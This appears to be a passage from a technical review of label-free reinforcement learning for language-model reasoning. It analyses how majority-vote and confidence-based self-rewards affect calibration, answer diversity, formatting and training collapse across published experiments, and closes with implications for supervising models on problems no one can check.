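Wilson and colleagues predict that self-generated labels will fail where many problems trigger the same misconception, but they didn't train a model on such problems. They used an artificial length rule instead, which shows what systematic errors do to an update but not how often a model's own misconceptions have that effect.

More votes don't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because they only make that answer more likely to win. If the model gives the correct one of two possible answers 40% of the time, a majority vote among 201 rollouts is wrong at least 98% of the time, according to a bound in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

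The same paper offers some indirect evidence about training. On AMC, the starting model's vote solved some problems that the trained model's vote did not. The paper attributes this to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers, but it did not isolate that cause.

Majority-vote training also reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9% on the 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. With ten options per question, a model would score about the same by guessing or by always choosing the same letter, so the score alone doesn't show what this model had learned. The size of the question set can't fully explain the drop, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 72.4% to 76.1% on the same questions.

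A direct test would compare two training sets with the same number of wrong majority answers and equally large majorities. The mistakes would come from a shared misconception in the first set and be unrelated in the second. If Wilson and colleagues are right, training on the first set should spread the misconception to new questions, while training on the second should do much less harm. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

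## Loss of calibration and of answer diversity

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Majority-vote training can raise accuracy while making calibration worse, because it trains the model to give its most common answer more often on every question, including those where that answer is wrong. It also removes the other answers, some of which were correct.

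The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence. If bin $B_m$ has average confidence $c(B_m)$ and accuracy $a(B_m)$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|a(B_m)-c(B_m)\big|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, and it can fall during training just because accuracy rises. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) therefore also reports positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Results also depend on whether confidence means the share of samples that agree, the probability of the tokens, or a percentage that the model writes down.

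### One hundred questions before and after sharpening

Suppose the majority answer has a 60% share on each of 100 questions. It is correct on 60 of them, and on the other 40 the correct answer has a 20% share. If we take the majority answer's share as the model's confidence, confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, and ECE is zero. A single sample is correct with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

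Sixteen samples nearly always include a correct one. Even on the 40 harder questions, the probability that all 16 are wrong is only $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, so overall pass@16 is about 0.99.

Now let training raise the majority share on every question and shrink the other answers in proportion. On the 40 questions with a wrong majority, the correct answer always keeps half of what is left:

| Majority share | Confidence minus accuracy | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
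|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 95% | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 99.9% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The majority answer is correct on the same 60 questions throughout. Pass@1 rises only because the model stops giving minority answers, which were wrong more often than the majority answer was. As training continues, each point gained in pass@1 also comes with a larger loss in pass@16. Going from 60% to 80% raises pass@1 by eight points and lowers pass@16 by six, while going from 95% to 99.9% raises pass@1 by two points and lowers pass@16 by 13.

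Pass@16 can fall while average accuracy rises because it depends on how evenly success is spread over the questions. The success rates here start at 60% and 20% and end near 100% and zero, and repeated attempts don't help on a question with a success rate near zero. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) derives this relationship and finds the same split into very high and very low success rates on GSM8K during long supervised fine-tuning, so self-reward is not the only kind of training that produces it.

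### Overconfidence, measured and inferred

Entropy can fall without calibration getting worse. If the majority had been right on 99 of the 100 questions, the model would have started out underconfident, and the same sharpening would have narrowed the gap from 0.39 to about 0.01. *CARE-RFT* (2026) says that token entropy is not a direct measure of calibration, but treats a collapse in entropy as a strong warning sign.

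Many claims about self-reward and overconfidence rest on this kind of inference. Yang and colleagues warn that minimizing entropy may eventually produce overconfidence, but they give no calibration figures. Prabhudesai and colleagues concede that a model trained on its own confidence can be confidently wrong, yet call theirs "well-calibrated overall" because its confidence correlated with accuracy. That correlation doesn't establish calibration. If a model is 99.9% confident when right and 99% confident when wrong, its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can still be badly calibrated.

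None of the studies discussed here reports ECE before and after reinforcement learning on majority votes, entropy or self-certainty. The closest direct measurements come from other kinds of self-training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested three common self-improvement methods and found that overconfidence grew with each iteration, leaving a large ECE at the end. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own outputs with the ordinary text-prediction loss and no reward. The model was calibrated at the start, and its mean confidence ended 4.9 points above its accuracy, a far smaller gap than the 40 points in the example. Because that procedure did not reward agreement, the result is weak evidence of how large the gap becomes when training does reward it.

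A final ECE is also hard to interpret without a starting value. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that, before any further training, base models' mean confidence was often considerably higher than their accuracy. Its method, which trains for calibration, improved both accuracy and the Brier score, so accuracy and calibration don't have to conflict. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses differences between token probabilities as a self-reward meant to improve calibration. The other self-rewards fail over repeated rounds, in which the improved model supplies the next preferences, but this paper leaves that setting to future work.

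For majority voting, other measurements provide some of the missing evidence. After the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, nearly all samples agreed and nearly all were wrong, so the gap between agreement and accuracy must have been close to its maximum of 1. The gap is harder to judge in a model that still works.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *CoVerRL* and call it the consensus trap. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with majority votes. Reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%, while the majority answer stayed correct on about 70% of problems. They infer overconfidence from this but do not report the calibration error, which can be roughly estimated from the two figures.

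When the vote is right, every response gets the right reward, so all the reward errors come from the 30% of problems where the vote is wrong. On those problems, the share of responses with the wrong reward rose from about 5/30, or 17%, to 20/30, or 67%. These responses gave either the wrong majority answer or the correct answer, so the wrong majority's average share was at most 17% at the start. At the end it was at least 33%, because the correct answer can't have more votes than the majority, and probably closer to 67%, because training makes correct minority answers less common.

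The model thus became at least twice as confident in its wrong majority answers, while its majority answers overall became no more accurate. Calculating the full calibration error would also require the majority's share on the problems where it was right. The model had not reached the limit of its ability. When Pan and colleagues also trained it to check its own solutions and drop problems that failed the check, pseudo-label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%.

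### Fewer correct answers among the samples

Losses of diversity are much better documented. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on majority votes, using three training sets and five tests. Of the 30 combinations, pass@1 rose in 28 and pass@16 fell in 24. Six of them show the range, in per cent:

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
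|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | MATH500 | MATH500 | 67.4 → 79.3 | 89.6 → 83.2 |
| 4B | MATH training set | AIME 2024 | 10.0 → 12.1 | 32.4 → 23.2 |
| 4B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0 → 16.7 | 32.4 → 16.7 |
| 4B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 → 4.6 | 30.0 → 18.5 |
| 8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 12.0 → 20.0 | 39.4 → 20.0 |
| 8B | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | 8.2 → 16.5 | 30.8 → 34.3 |

The third row shows a real model in the end state of the 100-question example. Pass@1 and pass@16 are both 16.7%, or five of the 30 questions, so the model gets those five right essentially every time and the other 25 essentially never. Before training, it solved about ten questions when given 16 attempts at each. If the model also settled on one answer to each of the 25, as the reward encourages, its confidence was near 100% while its accuracy was 17%.

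The last row is an exception. The 8B model's pass@16 rose on all four mathematics tests after training on MATH500, so sharpening does not always reduce coverage. Zhou and colleagues tested the 8B model trained on the MATH training set on broader benchmarks. On two of them, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, its pass@1 rose by three to six points while its pass@4 fell by less than a point.

Pass@k can also mislead on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options would reach a pass@16 of 99%. The 4B model's fall from 85.6% to 73.5% on GPQA after training on AIME 2024 therefore shows that its answers became less varied, but not that it lost knowledge.

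Other self-rewards showed the same tradeoff in matched runs on MATH500. For example, EMPO, which groups responses by meaning and rewards low entropy across the groups, raised the 4B model's pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 5.5% to 9.5%, while pass@16 fell from 30.0% to 26.3%.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a minority answer was correct when the majority answer was wrong. Under majority voting, this share fell from 45.1% at step 40 to 38.3% at step 105. Part of the fall could be because the model learned to solve the easier problems, leaving harder ones. But with their own method, which protects variety in the answers, the share rose from 45.3% to 55.5%, so the harder problems are unlikely to be the main cause of the fall.

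*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence of lost diversity. It measured pass@64 on the starting models and found that correct answers were often present when the majority was wrong. Its pass@32 figures after training come from a model trained with parts of the paper's own method. Yu says in conference slides that rewarding weak majorities severely degrades pass@n, but the comparison of majority votes with gold labels covers only pass@1. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 42.2% with majority votes and to 51.4% with gold labels. These results don't show how much of the gap between the two methods comes from lost diversity.

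The trade-off is clearest in the MATH500 experiment from *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, which compared 200 steps of majority-vote training with and without the bonus for rare answers. A separate reward model then picked the best of 32 new responses to each problem:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.354 | – | 0.603 |
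| Majority vote | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| Majority vote with bonus | 0.365 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

Plain majority-vote training is better for someone who needs one answer per question, while the bonus is better for someone who has a way to choose among 32 answers. In the second case, skipping this training altogether would have worked better still. The researchers picked problems so that half of the initial majorities were wrong, which puts majority voting at a disadvantage. Even so, a gain in pass@1 can hide the loss of answers that a checker could have used.

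### What gold-label training loses as well

A loss of calibration or diversity should be attributed to self-reward only if training with gold labels would not also have caused it. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), three methods that reward correct answers, including GRPO, improved pass@1 on two sets of mathematics problems, but all three did worse than the starting model with many attempts.

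A correctness reward permits some loss of variety because a model gets the same reward for repeating one correct solution as for producing many different ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that once all the probability is on correct responses, concentrating it on a single method doesn't lower the reward. This can't reduce pass@k on the question itself, because the answer is still correct. But since the model uses the same weights for all questions, the narrowing can also remove rare solutions to harder ones. Majority voting adds a direct loss, because it rewards the model for abandoning a correct answer whenever a wrong one has more votes.

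The experiments by Zhou and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that extra loss. They added the same three protections to both kinds of training on the MATH training set: a bonus for unusual reasoning, an entropy bonus, and a looser upper limit on clipping. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the additions raised pass@16 by this many points:

| Test | Added to majority voting | Added to gold-label training |
|---|---|---|
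| AIME 2024 | 24.4 | 12.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| MATH500 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| AMC | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| GPQA | 7.3 | 7.1 |

The average gain was 10.9 points with majority votes and 7.4 with gold labels. If these gains measure the variety that each baseline had lost, about two thirds of the loss under majority voting would also have occurred with gold labels. The estimate is crude, because the additions can also improve a model in other ways and most of the difference comes from the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning in general causes part of the fall in pass@16 after majority-vote training.

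Training on gold labels doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more confident and narrowed the gap in average probability between its correct and incorrect responses. Training only on tokens with non-negative advantages narrowed the gap further, which suggests that overconfidence grows mainly when training reinforces some responses without also penalizing others. Self-certainty training had a similar effect on programming problems, so that effect can't be counted as damage specific to self-reward.

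GRPO can cause miscalibration even when the reward encourages honest probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the log-likelihood of the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one. On synthetic data, GRPO ended with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without its division by the standard deviation of rewards. Accuracy was 0.75 in both cases. On data from a biological experiment, ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. A fair test of self-reward therefore has to use the same algorithm with self-generated labels and true labels.

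Two comparisons from earlier sections come close to such a test. In Wilson and colleagues' paired runs, the gap between the majority's share and single-sample accuracy grew by six points with majority votes and by at most one with gold labels. The growth is a sign of extra overconfidence, although the gap itself is not a calibration error, since it is 16 points even in the calibrated starting state of the 100-question example. In *From the Inside Out*, where majority votes had raised agreement faster than gold labels did, a penalty on excessive agreement narrowed the difference. Both results support the view that self-reward adds overconfidence beyond what training on gold labels produces. The addition was about five points in Wilson and colleagues' short run, far less than the 40 in the example.

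### Why confidence stops working as a filter

People often use a model's confidence to decide which answers to trust. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, 90% of its samples give the most common answer, and that answer is right for 45 questions. On the other 50, only 50% of its samples give the most common answer, which is right for 25 questions. Accepting only answers with more than 80% agreement leaves 50 answers, 90% of them correct. After training has pushed agreement to 99.9% on every question, the same rule accepts all 100 answers, and only 70% are correct. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, because 16 samples are now unanimous on about 98% of the questions in each group.

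Lowering the reported confidence from 99.9% to 70% would restore calibration on average, but it wouldn't separate the two groups or bring back the missing answers. Rescaling is useful only if correct answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, most of that ranking survived, and a correction that needed no labels worked well, reducing ECE from 0.247 to 0.057 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reference data. Agreement among samples loses its ranking sooner than token probabilities do, because it can't exceed 100%.

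Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty, a measure of token-level confidence, partly because earlier work had found it effective for selecting good answers among many candidates. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) notes that averaging over tokens can let high certainty in some parts of a response hide uncertainty in others, so a wrong response can outscore a correct one. Training on that average then favours responses that exploit this weakness, which makes the average worse at selecting good answers.

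Yu and colleagues weighted training problems by the model's confidence, giving less influence to problems on which its answers agreed less. Training remained stable when the weights were computed once from the starting model, but collapsed at around step 100 when they were recomputed from the current model. Without any weights, accuracy dropped sharply only after 1,500 steps, so recomputing the weights was worse than not using them. The recomputed weights rise as agreement rises during training, so they stop limiting the influence of problems that started with weak majorities.

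Discarding problems with little agreement didn't help either. Average accuracy was 41.7% when the researchers ignored problems on which fewer than three of 16 responses agreed, compared with 42.1% without this filter. The filter removes scattered guesses, but it keeps a wrong answer when most of the samples agree on it.

Agreement is no better as a signal for when to stop training. In the 100-question example, it rises from 60% to 99.9% in exactly the same way whether the majority is right on 60 questions or on 20, so no agreement threshold can distinguish a run that helps from one that harms. If the majority is right on 20 questions and the correct answer still gets 20% of the samples on the others, pass@1 would fall from 0.28 to 0.20.

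## Weaker gains in instruction-tuned and stronger models

Many of the models in the earlier experiments were base models, which often run past the length limit or leave the answer out of the required box. A reward can therefore raise their scores without teaching them any mathematics. Instruction-tuned models have mostly learned to avoid these mistakes already. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds and concluded that confidence rewards improve a base model for a while and then leave it worse than it started, but do little for an instruction-tuned model.

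### Three rewards over 80 steps

Zhang et al. trained on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with 128 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and a KL weight of 0.005. Eighty steps is about 1.4 passes through the set. They used self-certainty, average log-probability and token-level entropy as rewards, but not majority voting. Every 20 steps they scored one greedy response per problem on MATH500, GSM8K and AIME 2025. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/26, so a single question seems to be worth nearly four points. The other two tests are therefore more informative.

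The table gives MATH500 accuracy in per cent. Each cell shows the best checkpoint's accuracy after training began, then the accuracy at step 80. "Collapse" means that gradients became extremely large and responses suddenly shortened.

| Model | Start | Self-certainty | Average log-probability | Token-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3, then 45.4 | Collapse by step 20 | 54.0, then collapse by step 40 |
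| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1, then 53.2 | 70.4, then 66.5 | 74.8, then 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1, then 52.2 | 62.9, then 57.9 | 79.8, then 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 67.0 at step 80 | 66.5 at step 80 | 70.0, then 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1, then 49.6 | 57.9, then collapse by step 80 | 61.9, then collapse by step 60 |

Zhang and colleagues list the first four as base models. Of their 12 runs, six collapsed or ended below their starting score, and the other six ended above it. The result also depends on the test. Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty finished seven points below its starting score on MATH500 but two points above it on GSM8K.

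No checkpoint of the instruction-tuned model beat its starting score on MATH500 or GSM8K under any of the three rewards, and with self-certainty as the reward, GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.0% to 74.5%. "Little improvement" is therefore too mild a description for this model, though it is the only instruction-tuned model in the results table.

Two of the four "base" models in *No Free Lunch* had probably already gone through post-training. He et al. describe Qwen3-1.7B as instruction-aligned and distinguish it from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The sample responses in *No Free Lunch* fit that description, since Qwen3-1.7B spends almost 3,000 tokens proposing, doubting and rechecking answers before the paper's own training. Training on token-level entropy still raised the two models' MATH500 scores by 16 and 21 points. If they were indeed post-trained, instruction tuning doesn't by itself rule out large gains.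 It matters more whether the model still has an easily corrected habit that lowers its score.

### Right answers in the wrong format

Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 responses by correctness and by format. The scores match the self-certainty run:

| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format | All right answers |
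|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

The benchmark counts only the first category. That count rose by 28 in the first 20 steps, while the total number of right answers fell by two, so this model's entire early gain came from formatting. After step 20, almost no badly formatted answers were left to fix, and the loss of 28 right answers showed up in full in the benchmark count.

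The paper appears to have swapped the totals at step 40, which it gives as 235 right and 261 wrong. Its categories add up to 261 right, which matches the reported score of 52.6%. The real decline between steps 20 and 40 was about half the decline in the printed totals.

One sample problem, a product of eight sines, shows where the format errors come from. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct answer, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens, but then started checking it another way and hit the 3,072-token limit before boxing an answer. After 40 steps of entropy training, the model gave the same answer in a short derivation and stopped.

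Other papers report starting scores that are hard to explain by ability alone. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 43.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.9% for the 3-billion-parameter version. On the harder MATH500, the larger model did better, scoring 63.0% to the smaller one's 54.8%. It is therefore probably not worse at school arithmetic, so much of its 44-point gain on GSM8K after self-certainty training must have come from answering in a form the program could score. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 26.5% to 74.2% on GSM8K in 20 steps with self-certainty, which is just as suspicious.

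The baseline for the same model also varies between papers. Qwen3-1.7B starts at 58.7% on MATH500 in *No Free Lunch* and at 68.5% in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. That gap of almost 10 points is nearly three times the best gain Zhang et al. got on that model with self-certainty. Different length limits, prompts or sampling could explain it. A gain that small means little unless the untrained model is evaluated under the same settings, and those settings allow it to finish and format its answers.

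Zhang and colleagues also did not train a control model on a reward for format alone or on random rewards. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the format control, which accounted for only part of their instruction-tuned model's gain on AIME 2024.

He and colleagues offer better evidence that formatting does not explain all of the gain in mathematics-specialized models. They sampled 1,024 answers per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the majority vote was right 50.8% of the time. After majority-vote training on the same questions, the model's average single response was right 68.1% of the time. Missing boxes should hurt a vote among 1,024 samples much less than a single response, so the model had probably learned more than formatting. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the figures may not come from AIME 2024, the test that He and colleagues name. Zuo and colleagues reported only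 40.2% on AIME 2024 for this model after training.

### Mixing base and instruction-tuned weights

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of model to initial entropy. On their account, a base model is uncertain enough to benefit from becoming more decisive, while an instruction-tuned model is already decisive. To test this, they built intermediate models by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

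$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained each mixture with self-certainty:

| Instruction-tuned share $r$ | Initial entropy | Improvement in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or none |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or none |

The ordering by entropy fits the hypothesis, since the four mixtures with higher entropy improved and the two with lower entropy didn't. The sizes of the entropy drops fit less well. Raising $r$ from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered entropy by 0.22 and left a clear gain, but raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered entropy by only 0.05 and the gain disappeared. An entropy threshold could produce this pattern, but so could something else that changes with the weights.

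Formatting is the obvious possible explanation. A model with a fifth of its weights from the instruction-tuned version may already box its answers reliably, leaving training nothing easy to fix. Mixing changes both entropy and formatting, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Counting badly formatted responses for each mixture before training would have helped.

### Losing the words that start a second look

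Zhang and colleagues trace the decline that follows to 14 "transitional words", such as "but", "wait", "suppose", "check" and "alternatively", that often begin a correction or a new approach. The model tends to be uncertain when it writes these words, so rewarding certainty discourages them.

A short calculation shows the pressure. At one position in a response, let $p_v$ be the probability of token $v$, let $z_v$ be the score that determines it, and let $|V|$ be the size of the vocabulary. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that directly increases self-certainty has the effects

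$$\Delta z_v = \eta\left(p_v - \frac{1}{|V|}\right), \qquad \Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log p_v,\, p_v)$$

The covariance, taken over tokens drawn from the model, can't be negative because $\log p_v$ rises with $p_v$. Entropy therefore falls, or stays the same if the distribution is uniform. If "so" has a probability of 60% and "but" has 25%, both scores rise, but the score for "so" rises by $0.35\eta$ more, which makes "but" less likely relative to "so". The proof covers a simplified update. Actual training treats self-certainty as a fixed score for each sampled response and doesn't differentiate it token by token.

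Transitional words did become less frequent in the self-certainty runs, falling from 5.4% to 3.4% of the words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses over 80 steps, and from 0.7% to 0.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. In one problem about the remainder of a polynomial, Qwen3-1.7B before entropy training found the correct −13x + 3 and confirmed it by substituting 1 and −1, but then ran out of space. After 80 steps of entropy training, the model set up the problem correctly but added five coefficients wrongly and boxed −5x + 3 without checking it.

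This account explains why the same pressure can help at first and do harm later. It would also explain why Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost accuracy from the start. The share of transitional words in its responses fell from 0.5% to 0.3% in the first 20 steps, a drop similar to the base model's, but it had few overlong responses for the change to fix.

The evidence is only correlational, because nobody in these studies restored the suppressed words to see whether accuracy came back. Some of it also doesn't fit. Qwen3-4B used transitional words about as often at step 80 as at step 20, but its accuracy fell on all three tests over those steps. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* describes a response from late in self-certainty training that repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of a number but left out 142, which it had already computed as 284/2. In Wen and colleagues' runs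 on Qwen2.5-7B, training on self-certainty made responses considerably longer while accuracy drifted down. A model can evidently lose accuracy while checking more if its checks no longer catch errors.

### Fine-tuned models that last longer

He et al. seem to find the opposite of *No Free Lunch*, with fine-tuned models faring better than base models when trained on DAPO with majority votes. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on example responses improved at first and collapsed later. The base Llama model failed first, then the mathematics-specialized, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned ones. The Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning examples, mentioned earlier, didn't collapse at all.

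Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is an exception. Its majority-vote reward reached 1.0 by step 180, like the base model's, while the rewards of the mathematics-specialized and reasoning-trained versions stayed between 0.3 and 0.6. Training on reasoning seems to have protected the Qwen models, while general instruction tuning did not.

He et al. argue that these results count against the entropy account, because if high entropy improved reasoning, base models should have outperformed their fine-tuned versions. But Zhang et al. claim that high entropy leaves room for improvement, which concerns the early gain, while He et al. mainly measured how long a model trains before it collapses. A model's starting certainty can affect these two quantities in opposite directions.

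In the 100-question example from the previous section, a model whose majority answers start with a 60% share can gain 16 points of pass@1 by sharpening, while one that starts at 95% can gain only two. But the second model should take longer to collapse, because in Ding's theory, problems on which a model starts out confident damp a shared shift instead of amplifying it.

Zhang and colleagues' own table partly supports this. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing, but it took longer to collapse than the base model under two rewards. With average log-probability as the reward, the base model collapsed by step 20 and the instruction-tuned one by step 80. With token-level entropy, the base model collapsed by step 40 and the instruction-tuned one by step 60. Neither collapsed under self-certainty, but the instruction-tuned model still lost 14 points from its starting score,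 about as much as the base model lost from its peak.

### Collapse time as a forecast

He et al. propose using how long a model withstands self-reward to choose which model to train with gold labels. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy under majority voting falls below 1%. They reason that a model whose confidence tracks correctness should both last longer under self-reward and learn more from gold labels.

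They tested the idea on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. For each one, they compared the collapse step with the gain on AIME 2024 from one pass of gold-label training on DAPO. They describe the correlation as strong, and at least as good as a forecast from the gap between pass@256 and pass@1. To save time, they also repeated the measurement with a mini-batch size of 1, which speeds up collapse. The seven models then failed at these steps:

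22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195.

The ranking stayed roughly the same as with slower settings, but the values form two clusters, with three models below 25 steps and four above 110. Any measure that separates weak models from strong ones will correlate well with gains if the strong models gain more, even if it ranks the models within each group no better than chance. Seven models are too few to show whether this measure does better than chance within each group. That matters because a developer would more often choose between two good candidates than between a good one and a bad one.

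The method trains without gold labels but needs them to find the step at which the model collapsed, because reward accuracy compares the self-reward with the gold-label reward. The claim that it needs no gold labels is therefore wrong as it stands.

Reward accuracy isn't easy to replace with a label-free signal. The majority-vote reward also approached 1 in the run on 32 problems, where accuracy held up, so a reward near 1 isn't enough to identify a collapse. A jump in KL divergence might work, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, but He and colleagues didn't test it. A small labelled sample would probably be enough to detect reward accuracy falling below 1%, so the method would still need a few labels.

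The paper's estimate of a 5.6-fold reduction in computation is also uncertain. It assumes that the seven short runs, which total 662 steps, used 32 problems per step. With the default setting of 64, the reduction would be 2.8-fold.

A late collapse predicts gains from training with gold labels. It does not directly indicate how much a model would gain from training on its own votes or confidence, and the results on instruction-tuned models are a reason to treat the two kinds of gain separately.

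### Tuned models in 2026

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* compares the gains with what gold labels achieved on the same models. It trained three models on MATH and averaged accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests. For every reward in the table, the scores come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so they leave out any later decline:

| Model | Before | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Gold labels |
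|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 43.8 |

Gold labels raised the instruction-tuned Llama model's score by only 2.9 points, compared with 12.1 for the mathematics-specialized Qwen model. Majority voting achieved about five sixths of that Llama gain. Part of the apparent weakness of self-reward on tuned models is therefore limited room for improvement, which affects gold labels too. Self-certainty achieved less than a tenth of the gold-label gain on Llama, but about nine tenths on both Qwen models.

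Limited room for improvement doesn't explain every weak result. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 11 points on MATH500 when trained with gold labels but almost nothing when trained with token-level entropy. The gain from gold labels shows that the model still had plenty to learn, but its own confidence was a poor training signal for learning it.

Continued training erased the gains that self-certainty had produced. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reports that Qwen3-1.7B's validation accuracy fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. The Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero. Fine-tuned models were more resistant to collapse under majority voting, but this evidently doesn't hold for every self-reward.

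The largest models in these comparisons have only 8 billion parameters. They come from He and colleagues' runs and include both fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of Llama. Shafayat and colleagues' larger Qwen3-14B-Base still collapsed on DAPO, but it was a base model. If larger tuned models start out more accurate and more certain, sharpening should help them less on problems they already answer consistently. It is unclear how long they would last before failing on problems at the edge of their ability, and within the Qwen3 and Llama families the larger model sometimes failed first.

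## What the failures mean for supervising models beyond human ability

If a model's agreement with itself could stand in for gold labels, developers could train models on problems that nobody can check. Yang and colleagues describe a shift in which people hand over first the scoring of answers and later the writing of tasks, but still set objectives and safety limits and carry out audits. They warn that a model, its task generator and its evaluator may adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stops improving.

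The argument for label-free supervision is that a pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge that it doesn't reliably use. Training it to give mutually consistent answers could bring this knowledge out, even where its supervisors lack it. On problems beyond human ability, this works only if the model already has the knowledge, agreement among its answers is a sign that they're correct on those particular problems, its errors don't have a common cause, and someone notices when training stops helping.

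### Drawing out what a model already knows

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label whole datasets with no human labels to learn from. Their algorithm searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, this mutual predictability is

$$P = \sum_i \log p(y_i\,|\,x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})$$

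and the score of the whole set is

$$U = \alpha P - I$$

Here $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labeled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises $U$ and some that lower it, accepting the latter less often as the search goes on. In this basic version, the model that scores the labels stays fixed during the search, so its scoring can't drift as it does when a training run keeps recomputing its own votes.

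Fine-tuning on these labels gave accuracies close to those from gold labels:

| Task | Model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced human labels) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold labels) |

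The last task comes closest to supervision beyond human ability, because human annotators got only about 60% of a 100-pair sample right. The researchers could measure the model's success because the bloggers had stated their own gender, a record that wouldn't exist for a problem no one can check.

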